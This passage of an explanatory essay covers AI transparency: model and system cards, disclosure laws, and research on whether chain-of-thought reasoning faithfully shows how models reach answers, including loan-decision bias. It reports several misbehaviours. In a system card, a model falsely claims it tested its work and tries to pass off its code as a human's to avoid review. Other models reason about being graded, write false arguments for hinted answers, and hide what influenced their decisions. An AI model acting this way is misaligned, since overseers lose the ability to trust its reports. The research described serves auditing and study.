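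Such a fix may work only on cases like those in the benchmark. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found a related problem in "unlearning", a family of methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They examined models that other researchers had treated with these methods to make them worse at answering questions about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the activity of individual neurons helped show how. An engineer who relied on the low test scores would have thought that the knowledge was gone.

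## Do model cards help anyone repair a model?

An engineer who builds on another company's model usually can't see its training data or change its internals, so the model card may be the most detailed account available. The format comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which a group mostly at Google presented at a conference in January 2019. The paper proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record for readers including the model's developers, programmers who use its output, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, and people affected by its decisions.

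The nine sections of a card cover the model's details (such as its developer, version and type), its intended use, the factors that may affect its performance, the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. These factors can be groups of people, types of camera or lighting conditions, and the card should give separate results for each. If the training data is proprietary, developers may describe it only briefly.

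One of the paper's sample cards is for a model that scores how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the card shows that version 5 handled them much more evenly. This would help an engineer, because the card locates the fault and the test sentences are public. But users had found the fault, and the developers had repaired it, before anyone wrote the card. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that routine cards would catch such faults earlier. Their other sample card covers a smile detector that was often wrong when it labelled older men as smiling. Based on that result, they suggest further training on pictures of older men as a possible repair.

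Neither card explains how the model reaches an output. Cards mostly describe how a model behaves in tests and how the company built it, so a card can leave out a lot, or mislead with accurate numbers, without misrepresenting the mechanism. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) sampled 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that more than 80% had nothing on interpretability. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a separate kind of card for explanations of individual decisions.

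### From two pages to 319

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted partners. Willison noted that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two was 319 pages long. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a regular reviewer of these cards found it very similar to the cards for Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, and for two models released in between. The reviewer skipped the parts that had hardly changed.

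System cards are longer partly because a general-purpose model has no single task to test. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 119 pages on whether the models behave as intended, 56 on capability tests, and 42 on evaluations of catastrophic risk. Its introduction describes training in less than a page. *Behold Mythos!* lists the number of parameters, the architecture, and the training data and methods as undisclosed.

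The catastrophic-risk chapter mainly supports the decision to release the model. It compares test results with thresholds that Anthropic set in its Responsible Scaling Policy. For example, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could help people make known chemical or biological weapons but had not crossed the threshold for novel ones, a judgment it called much less clear than for earlier models. The introduction also includes statements that seem to serve a legal purpose, such as naming the Irish company that is the provider in Europe.

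An outside auditor could check some of the capability results, since many come from public benchmarks. The card also reports tests by outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. But *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an audit by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results. These depend on Anthropic's own test software, large amounts of computing power or settings that the public can't use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google.

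The safeguards also make evaluation harder, because an older model may answer instead when Fable 5 detects a sensitive topic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in one company's test set. The evaluator therefore has to choose between testing Fable 5 itself and testing what customers get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as requiring secure access to non-public information, which a published card can't supply.

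The card also gives engineers five examples of mistakes that Mythos 5 made at work, which they could read as bug reports. In one, the model said it had tested its work from end to end but hadn't. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Anthropic presents these mistakes as shortcomings relative to human researchers, which supports its claim that the model can't yet replace them.

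Another chapter tracks how often the model reasons about being graded. This reasoning became more common during training, differed between groups of coding tasks, and was rarer in ordinary use. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's internal activity to reduce it, the model's style of communication in coding tasks changed. An engineer would want this kind of experiment, although only someone with access to the model's internals could repeat it. The experiment also makes this chapter an exception among model cards, because the chapter makes claims about the mechanism that could be unfaithful.

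The card reports that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did. Anthropic largely fixed this by changing the instructions that its Claude app gives the model, and said it was working on the problem in training for future models. A company that builds its own app on the model presumably doesn't get those instructions, so its engineers should test for the fault themselves.

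### A card beside a post-mortem

A post-mortem such as OpenAI's account of the sycophantic ChatGPT update traces one fault back to a suspected cause. A system card reports hundreds of results, most of them from before release, and seldom explains why a result was bad. It also can't cover faults that arise later, like the server problems that affected Claude in August 2025. *Silent Updates* (2026) proposes a scorecard for rating how well companies disclose changes to models already in use.

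Outsiders can write post-mortems too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an independent investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, which METR published in August 2026. According to its title, the investigation covers the behaviour, reasoning and collaboration of the AI agents involved.

Sometimes a card does explain a problem that users would struggle to diagnose. In the original Fable 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests to develop advanced language models. According to Simula, the safeguard lowered performance without explicit notice to users. An engineer who got poor help with a training pipeline could have spent days rewriting prompts even though the card explained the cause.

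Two days after the release, Anthropic changed the safeguard so that an older Claude model takes over and Anthropic's apps tell the user. It also rewrote the card to match. The timing suggests that public criticism of the disclosure prompted the change. If so, the card helped get the safeguard repaired, though by embarrassing the company rather than by guiding an engineer. The revision isn't evidence of drift, because the safeguard changed along with its description.

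### Accurate numbers that mislead

The clearest example of an accurate but misleading result comes from OpenAI's April 2025 card for its o3 model. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no more capable. But OpenAI had used an easier format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, had both models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

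Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) use this case in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to argue that developers should explain how their choice of test affects the result. The case doesn't show bad faith, because OpenAI stated the format and SecureBio recommended the harder format only after the card came out. Still, someone deciding whether o3 needed stronger safeguards than o1 could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

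Reed and colleagues compared the o3 card with those for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a checklist from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). Of the 23 criteria in their summary, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one card, but no card met the other seven. For example, none gave full details of how the testers got the best performance from the model, or specified what result would prove the company's conclusions wrong, and an auditor needs both. Other omissions varied between companies. Google, for instance, didn't compare Gemini with human experts on these tests, and when Reed and colleagues added the comparison, Gemini beat the experts on three of six. The three companies were among the most open at the time, so the typical card was probably worse.

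A card's summary can also give a better impression than its details. Simula points out that tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in Anthropic's Fable 5 card, found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The executive summary leaves this out and describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. A ratio alone doesn't show how common the behaviour is, and the summary does mention that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions. But Simula seems right that the details are more worrying than the summary, and an auditor who read only the summary would miss the test result.

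Verbal risk ratings are even harder to check. The June card's summary rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low". A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the company had assessed Fable 5's risk as "very low", and compared the new model with that assessment. The two documents may refer to slightly different judgments, but either way, an outsider can't tell what evidence would move the rating from "low" to "very low".

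### What do cards leave out?

The largest older study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), covered 32,111 cards on Hugging Face as of October 2022. More than half of the models there had no card, but those with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of cards had a section on training, 17% had one on limitations, and 15% had one on evaluation. The average card was 191 words long.

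In an experiment, Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none, and compared these models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose moderately, which is decent evidence that cards help people choose a model, but the experiment didn't measure whether anyone found or fixed a fault.

*AI Transparency Atlas* found evaluation metrics in over 90% of its 100 cards. The difference from Liang and colleagues' results probably largely reflects the choice of models and changes since 2022, so it isn't a reliable measure of progress. The newer cards also often covered safety evaluations, bias and limitations, but seldom in depth.

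The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI companies on 100 kinds of disclosure, in model cards or elsewhere. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), assessed 13 companies. Their average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Much of the fall could come from stricter criteria, only nine of which were unchanged, and a different set of companies. But fewer companies also agreed to submit reports, 7 of 23 in 2025 compared with 14 of 19 in 2024.

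The Index shows a large gap between publishing a result and letting others rerun the test.

| Companies out of 13 that published | Capabilities | Risks | Effect of safety measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Code and prompts to reproduce them | 2 | 1 | 0 |

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, an engineer can't tell whether a high score reflects skill or memorized answers. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because those results help sell models, while reporting risks could invite lawsuits.

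Some of the missing information is in other documents. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined what developers of code-writing models disclose about ethical sourcing. Standards for model cards and dataset cards cover 14 of the 20 topics it checked, but technical papers had the best disclosure on ten topics, while cards had the best on only four. When the researchers followed references to related documents, the score for one of IBM's Granite models rose from 32 to 85, while the score for Kimi K2.7 Code stayed at 22. A card with little information may mean that the information is elsewhere or that the developer never published it.

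### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document them. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply, and its *Model Documentation Form* lists what to record. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the list includes a model's technical properties, training, energy consumption and intended use. A company completes the form for each version of a model and keeps it available for ten years.

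Crosses on the form show which items are for regulators and which are for *downstream providers*, meaning companies that build the model into their own systems. Downstream providers should receive their items without asking, while regulators must request theirs and state the purpose. The form therefore separates readers whom Mitchell and colleagues wanted to serve with one document. Model providers needn't publish the form, although the Act also requires them to publish a summary of the training data. These duties began in August 2025, with penalties from August 2026.

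California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Developers of the most powerful models must publish a transparency report with each new model, including its intended uses, restrictions on use, languages and types of output. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved. ZwillGen (2025) adds that they must publish a safety framework, update it every year, and report risk assessments to the state. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on independent evaluation and reporting, reached the House of Representatives in July 2026.

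Neither the EU form nor SB 53 requires developers to publish what an engineer would need to reproduce a fault, such as test prompts, code and the settings used. SB 53's incident reports could come closer to post-mortems, but they go to the state.

### Fuller disclosure or standard phrases?

*OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes the California legislature's finding that voluntary reports were inconsistent and that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Early signs suggest that rules affect what companies disclose. Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its safety framework, in line with the EU code. Companies that signed the code also scored 11 points higher on the Index than those that didn't, but the code was too new to have caused the difference.

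Another California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data, but its small penalty may limit its effect. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) puts the penalty at up to $2,500 per violation and argues that a developer might rationally accept it to avoid a much larger copyright or privacy case. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic describes its training data as a proprietary mix of public internet information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, a description that could fit many other models.

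Standard phrases were common before these laws. In Liang and colleagues' study, 89% of the limitations sections for the 100 most popular models contained disclaimers, such as a warning that the model wasn't intended for production. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections still often rely on warnings like "may generate harmful content", without describing how the model was tested or when it failed. Such a warning is true of almost every language model, so an engineer can't use it to decide what to investigate.

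But a standard form can also lead companies to disclose more. In 2025 the Index gave companies sample answers for the first time, and their disclosures became more alike. IBM copied the format of the samples most closely and earned the highest score in the Index's history, 95 out of 100. For risk evaluations, it reported a separate score for each type of harm instead of referring readers to another document.

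The questions on a form probably matter more than whether everyone uses the same form. The Index used to give credit for any clear description of several capabilities, and a phrase as vague as "text generation" could qualify. It now gives credit for naming the capabilities the company specifically trained the model to have, and only seven of the 13 companies did so.

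## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought is probably the easiest explanation of a model to get. Suppose a bank uses a language model to review loan applications. Before rejecting an applicant, the model writes three paragraphs about their income, debts and savings, and concludes that the debts are too high. An auditor can read this as a justification, like a loan officer's memo, while an engineer can read it as a trace, like a program's log of its operations.

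Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, 244 presented them as a way to make models interpretable. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

A program's log is reliable because a programmer tied each entry to the operation it records. A model's chain of thought has no such tie to the model's calculations. But it isn't quite a post-hoc explanation, because it can affect the answer. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far feeds into the next one. If the model writes that someone's debts take up 60% of their income, the rest of its answer can depend on that figure. Finding out whether it did in a particular case requires an experiment.

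### How a model adds

The most direct experiment compares a model's internal computation with what it wrote. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some internal components estimated the sum, while others computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens.

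That is how schools teach addition, and the arithmetic is correct, but the model did not add that way. An engineer trying to fix a fault in the model's addition would waste time looking for the carrying step.

The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the example shows only that a model can describe its own mechanism wrongly. If it had written out the carrying steps first, the answer might have depended on them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, describe this kind of tracing as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples.

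### The hint test

One test needs no access to the model's internals. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very likely caused the switch. The tester then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced a way to test whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to their prompts, such as a pattern in the answers to the worked examples. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning didn't mention these features. As the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, if the answer changes with a feature that the reasoning never mentions, the answer can't depend only on the question as the reasoning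 presents it.

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the hint experiment on models trained to reason at length. According to Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A or made-up metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When a hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

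Reasoning that omitted the hints was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned them, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space. The researchers also trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems so that it would rely more on its written reasoning. It began to mention hints more often, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer. One model, asked which of four things increases cancer risk, saw a hint for "fish" and wrote a long argument that fish was correct. This training rewarded only the answers, not the reasoning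 text, so it doesn't test the drift hypothesis.

Anthropic acknowledges that the set-up was contrived. The questions were also easy enough that the models could answer without reasoning in writing, so harder tasks might produce more complete reasoning.

### Omission or falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test confuses an incomplete chain of thought with a false one. No short text can describe everything that happens in a large neural network, so omitting a hint isn't enough to make a chain of thought unfaithful.

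Researchers ran the hint test on three small models, and in every setting it classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same texts, including one that replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It often did, in up to 60% of cases for one model, so some of the reasoning that omitted the hint still affected the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question and looked for any that mentioned the hint. With the professor hint, one model had about a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the 90% as a sign that the model had left out the hint because space was limited. But someone judging one decision usually has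 only one chain of thought, and if it omits the hint, it is incomplete even if the model would have mentioned the hint on another run.

As with an adverse action notice, how much the omission matters depends on what the text claims to be. Omitting the hint is harmless in working notes but not in a statement of the main reasons. Besides omitting the hint, the argument for fish misstates the grounds for the answer.

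### Newer models

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) acknowledged, in their written reasoning, hints that had changed their answers. The test used 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, and model size made little difference. The models acknowledged hints about cheating, such as unauthorised access to the answers, most often (79.4%), and claims that the model had given the same answer before least often (35.5%).

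DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% for faithfulness, almost double what Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the two studies judged acknowledgment differently. The judging method can have a large effect. On the same responses from Qwen3.5-27B, one method gave 68.3% and another gave 98.9%. An auditor shouldn't put much weight on a single faithfulness percentage, especially when comparing models from different studies.

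These models produce a final answer as well as the reasoning, and many users read only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both the reasoning and the answer for words connected with the hint in about 10,500 cases where the hint pointed to a wrong option and the model chose it.

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
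| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The most extreme model was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which used such words in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its 819 final answers. Searching for words is a crude method, because a model can use listed words such as "evaluation" and "source" without referring to a hint, particularly in a long text. But the gap is too large for this to explain most of it. An engineer with the full logs would often find the hint, while an auditor who received only the final answers would miss it.

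There is some dispute about whether the hint test still works on the newest models. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model used hints much less than earlier models did, and hardly at all in some settings, which made the test less informative. METR researchers had similar trouble with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time and tried to solve the problems itself (*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, 2025).

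Newer Claude models still follow hints, and much more often when the hint is correct. They are also less likely to mention a correct hint than a wrong one, so a test that uses only wrong hints, as Young's did, may make the reasoning look more faithful than it is. In addition, many commercial models now show outsiders only a summary of their reasoning. If the summary leaves out a hint, outsiders can't tell whether the full reasoning mentioned it.

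### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

The hint test looks for causes that the written reasoning leaves out. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether that reasoning affected the answer. They cut it short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the model gave the same answer after one sentence of four as after all four, the other three probably weren't needed.

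How often the reasoning changed the final answer depended heavily on the task. The rate was less than 10% on three sets of science questions and more than 60% on algebra word problems.

In a second test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let it continue. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two figures and chosen 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%, so in that case the answer clearly depended on the written steps.

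The researchers also checked two less obvious ways the text could mislead. The model might benefit only from the extra computing time it gets while writing, but replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy. Or it might hide information in its choice of words, but rewording the reasoning left performance about the same.

These tests can't establish that the written reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A model may be able to answer immediately that copper conducts electricity, and then write an accurate explanation that it didn't need for the answer. An answer can also depend on written reasoning that leaves out an important influence. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat each test as ruling out one kind of failure.

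They also found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* re-examines that result with other models and, as its title suggests, questions whether the test measures faithfulness. A model that can answer correctly without written steps has little need for them, so a better model can get a lower faithfulness score.

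Jia and Mu's newer experiments support the idea that difficulty matters. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they corrupted one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B, an older and fairly small model.

| Task | Accuracy without interference | Corrupted step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
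| General knowledge exams | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The researchers had corrupted numbers in the school maths but statements in the other two, and this difference could have explained the pattern. So they also corrupted statements in the school maths, which misled the model 6.5% of the time, and numbers in harder arithmetic, which misled it 64.5% of the time. Difficulty therefore seems to matter much more than the type of error.

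When a model gives the same answer after researchers corrupt a step in its reasoning, it's hard to tell whether it ignored the step or noticed the error and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model to sort these cases, and the share it classed as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the sorting model's instructions. This is a problem for auditors, because only a model that corrects the error is using its written reasoning.

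### Which steps matter?

A chain of thought can run to hundreds of steps, and an engineer wants to know which of them to examine. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as the change it makes to the chance of the final answer. They take the text up to just before the step, let the model finish from there 50 times, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. Then they do the same with the step included. In symbols,

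$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

Here *s* is the text so far and *a* is the next step. *V*(*s*) is the chance of reaching the original answer from *s*, and *Q*(*s*,*a*) is that chance after the model writes *a*. The difference, *A*, is the step's importance.

In one geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decided to check again, which had no effect on its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94% because it had found a wrong sign. Du and colleagues say the two steps can't be told apart from the text alone. That seems a little strong, since the second names a particular point, but a reader could easily have flagged both as important, or neither.

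They then tested how well other language models could pick out the important steps by reading. A step counted if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points, which was true of only about 2% of steps. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of what was achievable on new problems from the same sources. (Nobody could score 100%, because the importance of each step is itself an estimate from a limited number of runs.)

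Training the judges on examples helped mostly when the final answer was wrong. In those cases, 55% to 60% of the steps that trained judges ranked in the top 0.5% were important, close to the achievable maximum. When the answer was right, only 8% to 16% were important, although the maximum was about 72%. This may be partly because models often reach a wrong answer by simply asserting it at the end, which is easy to spot.

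An engineer who wants to find a mistake could therefore get some help from a trained judge, but an auditor who wants to know why a correct decision was correct would get very little. The study tested small Qwen3 models, mostly on maths, so larger models might give different results. The measure can also give a score of zero to a step that is essential to the logic, because the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent anyway.

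Du and colleagues also applied their measure to the hint test. They gave a small model 100 moral questions, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. At least one important step appeared in 58% of responses without the cue, but in only 15% of responses with it. In their example of a response with the cue, the answer was nearly certain from the start. Even a chain of thought that mentions the cue may therefore not have affected the answer.

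### The case for reading it anyway

METR replied to the hint studies in August 2025, arguing that a chain of thought is better seen as a scratchpad than as a story about the model's thinking. If a task is too hard to do without the scratchpad, some of the work has to appear there, and a reader can learn a lot from it even if it isn't a full account.

To test this, METR's researchers replaced the multiple-choice questions with maths problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so it couldn't guess the answer. They then added clues of varying difficulty. Easy clues stated the answer outright, while harder ones hid it, for example in a calculation or an email about a brainteaser. For each clue, they checked whether the model could work out the answer without writing anything first.

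In 21,272 runs, the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. The researchers found only three of these runs in which the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown how it worked the clue out. They also built a detector, another language model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It correctly classified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It did almost as well on the easy clues, which the models often used without mentioning them.

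This is good evidence that written reasoning can be very informative. But reasoning passed METR's relaxed test of faithfulness if it either mentioned the clue or showed every major step. In one of METR's invented examples, a model gets 23 from the clue "7 + 8 * 2", writes out both steps of the calculation, and attributes the numbers to a dream. This reasoning passes the relaxed test and would probably satisfy an engineer, who can see which calculation led to the answer, but it should not satisfy an auditor who needs to know where the numbers came from.

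The detector's alarms would also be less reliable if the behaviour were rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the other 9,900, so roughly four in five alarms would be false. METR's researchers had to write a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and that prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

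METR's argument is strongest for behaviour that takes planning or calculation. It is much weaker for simple prejudice, because a model can favour or reject an applicant for their religion without writing out any reasoning.

### Could a lender use the reasoning in a notice?

Suppose the bank's language model rejects an applicant and the bank copies the reasons from the chain of thought into the adverse action notice. The notice must give the actual principal reasons, so it would be wrong if it left out a factor that decided the case or named one that didn't.

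In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven language models left factors that affected their decisions out of their written reasoning, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A separate language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might affect decisions. For each factor, the researchers created pairs of applications meant to differ only in that factor, and compared the decisions. They reported a factor if it had a statistically significant effect and the models cited it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

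| Factor | Model | Increase in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority applicant | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 points |
| Proficient English | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 points |
| Formal tone | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 points |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points |
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.8 points |

One pair of applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. In the rejection, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem, and in the approval, it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It did not cite religion in either decision. A notice listing "debt-to-income ratio" would look normal to an examiner, and the ratio may well have counted against the applicant. But if religion decided the outcome, the notice would omit a principal, and illegal, reason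 for the rejection.

Bias is hard to prove for a single applicant. The researchers ran each version of an application once, and a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so some of the changed decisions were probably due to chance. The evidence of bias comes from the pattern across thousands of applications. Some edits may have changed more than the intended factor, although a quality check removed the worst. The method can also miss bias. It counts a model as citing religion even if the model writes that religion is irrelevant, so it would pass over a model that falsely denied using religion in its decisions, which is worse than leaving religion out of its reasoning.

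An engineer who relied on the chain of thought to repair the model would try to fix the wrong thing. They might adjust how the model weighs debt, when they should first remove the sentence about religion and run the applications again.

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report the other kind of error, in which a model names a factor that it can't have used. They made two versions of each of 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had rejected, with the same finances but different neighbourhoods. The two neighbourhoods had similar income levels, but one had a large minority population and the other was mostly white. Four small language models had to approve or deny each version and, for a denial, choose from nine standard reasons.

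The models gave credit history as a reason even though the applications contained none. One model, adapted for finance, cited it in 52.6% of its denials for majority-Black neighbourhoods in Georgia and 45.9% of those for matched white neighbourhoods, counting only applicants it denied in both versions. Even if "credit history" meant that the history was missing, that would not explain the difference, because it was missing from both versions. In a real denial notice, giving this reason would break the rule that a lender may name only factors it actually considered.

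Another of the models, Mistral-7B, denied the two versions at nearly the same rate, but its stated reasons for denial differed, which an audit of approval rates alone would have missed. For majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the matched white neighbourhoods.

The researchers also tried telling the models to make fair decisions that comply with ECOA. The gap in the use of "other" was then significant in 35 of 60 combinations of model, state and group, up from 20 without the instruction. The models gave vaguer reasons when told to comply, which looks a bit like drift. But the instruction also changed some decisions, and the drift hypothesis concerns cases where the decisions stay the same. The models also picked reasons from a list and wrote no chain of thought. Larger models with complete applications might do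 better.

Asking a model to explain itself separately doesn't seem to help much. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) asked language models whether each input made an outcome such as a loan default more or less likely, and compared their replies with SHAP. On average, the replies matched SHAP a bit more than 50% of the time. SHAP is an imperfect standard, as the engineers' tests showed, but agreement that low gives a lender no reason to trust the replies. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) sensibly treats such explanations as claims that still need to be checked.

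A lender could test a chain of thought the same way, by changing the fact in the application behind each reason the model wrote and running the model enough times to see whether the chance of rejection falls. It should also vary facts that the model never mentioned, starting with legally protected characteristics. The federal guidance on model risk doesn't cover generative AI, so it wouldn't prompt a bank to run these tests, but the duty to give accurate reasons still applies. Human loan officers can also leave out their real reasons, but a bank can't test them by repeatedly showing them the same application with one fact changed.

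## What happens when explanations are rewarded for being acceptable?

If religion affects a language model's loan decision but the model's explanation mentions only debt, the explanation is misleading. The loan experiments don't establish why this happens. Under the drift hypothesis, one possible cause is that somebody rewarded the model's explanations for being acceptable.

Companies can apply that pressure in several ways. A lender can run several explanation methods on one decision and send the result least likely to cause trouble, or reword a single result to match language that regulators have accepted before. A developer can train a language model to write explanations that readers approve of. Of these, only training changes the model, which may then make different decisions as well as explain them differently. This makes drift harder to identify, because a new explanation of a new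 decision could be faithful.

### Picking the most acceptable of 100 explanations

A simple calculation helps show when pressure for approval should lower faithfulness. Suppose a lender has 100 candidate explanations for one rejection and sends the one its examiner would find most acceptable. Let *F* be a candidate's faithfulness and *B* its appeal, meaning everything else the examiner likes about it, such as familiar wording. Acceptability is *F* + *B*. The average candidate scores 0 on both, so picking at random would give an expected *F* of 0.

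Suppose that *F* and *B* are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most faithful of the 100 candidates then has an expected *F* of about 2.5, and the most acceptable has an expected *F* of about 1.8. The lender loses some faithfulness by choosing on acceptability, but still does far better than it would by picking at random.

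But the true explanation can be unappealing. If a model rejected someone because of where they shop, saying so invites a complaint, while "insufficient income" probably doesn't. If *B* has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.7 with *F*, the most acceptable explanation has an expected *F* of about −0.7, which is worse than a random pick.

Both results come from one formula. The most acceptable of 100 candidates is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and its expected faithfulness is

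$$\mathbb{E}[F_{\text{chosen}}]=2.51\times\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(F,\,F+B)}{\operatorname{SD}(F+B)}$$

In the independent case, the covariance is 1 and the standard deviation is √2, which gives 1.8. In the other case, the covariance is 1 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.4. The variance of *F* + *B* is 1 + 4 − 2.8 = 2.2, so its standard deviation is 1.48, and the result is −0.7.

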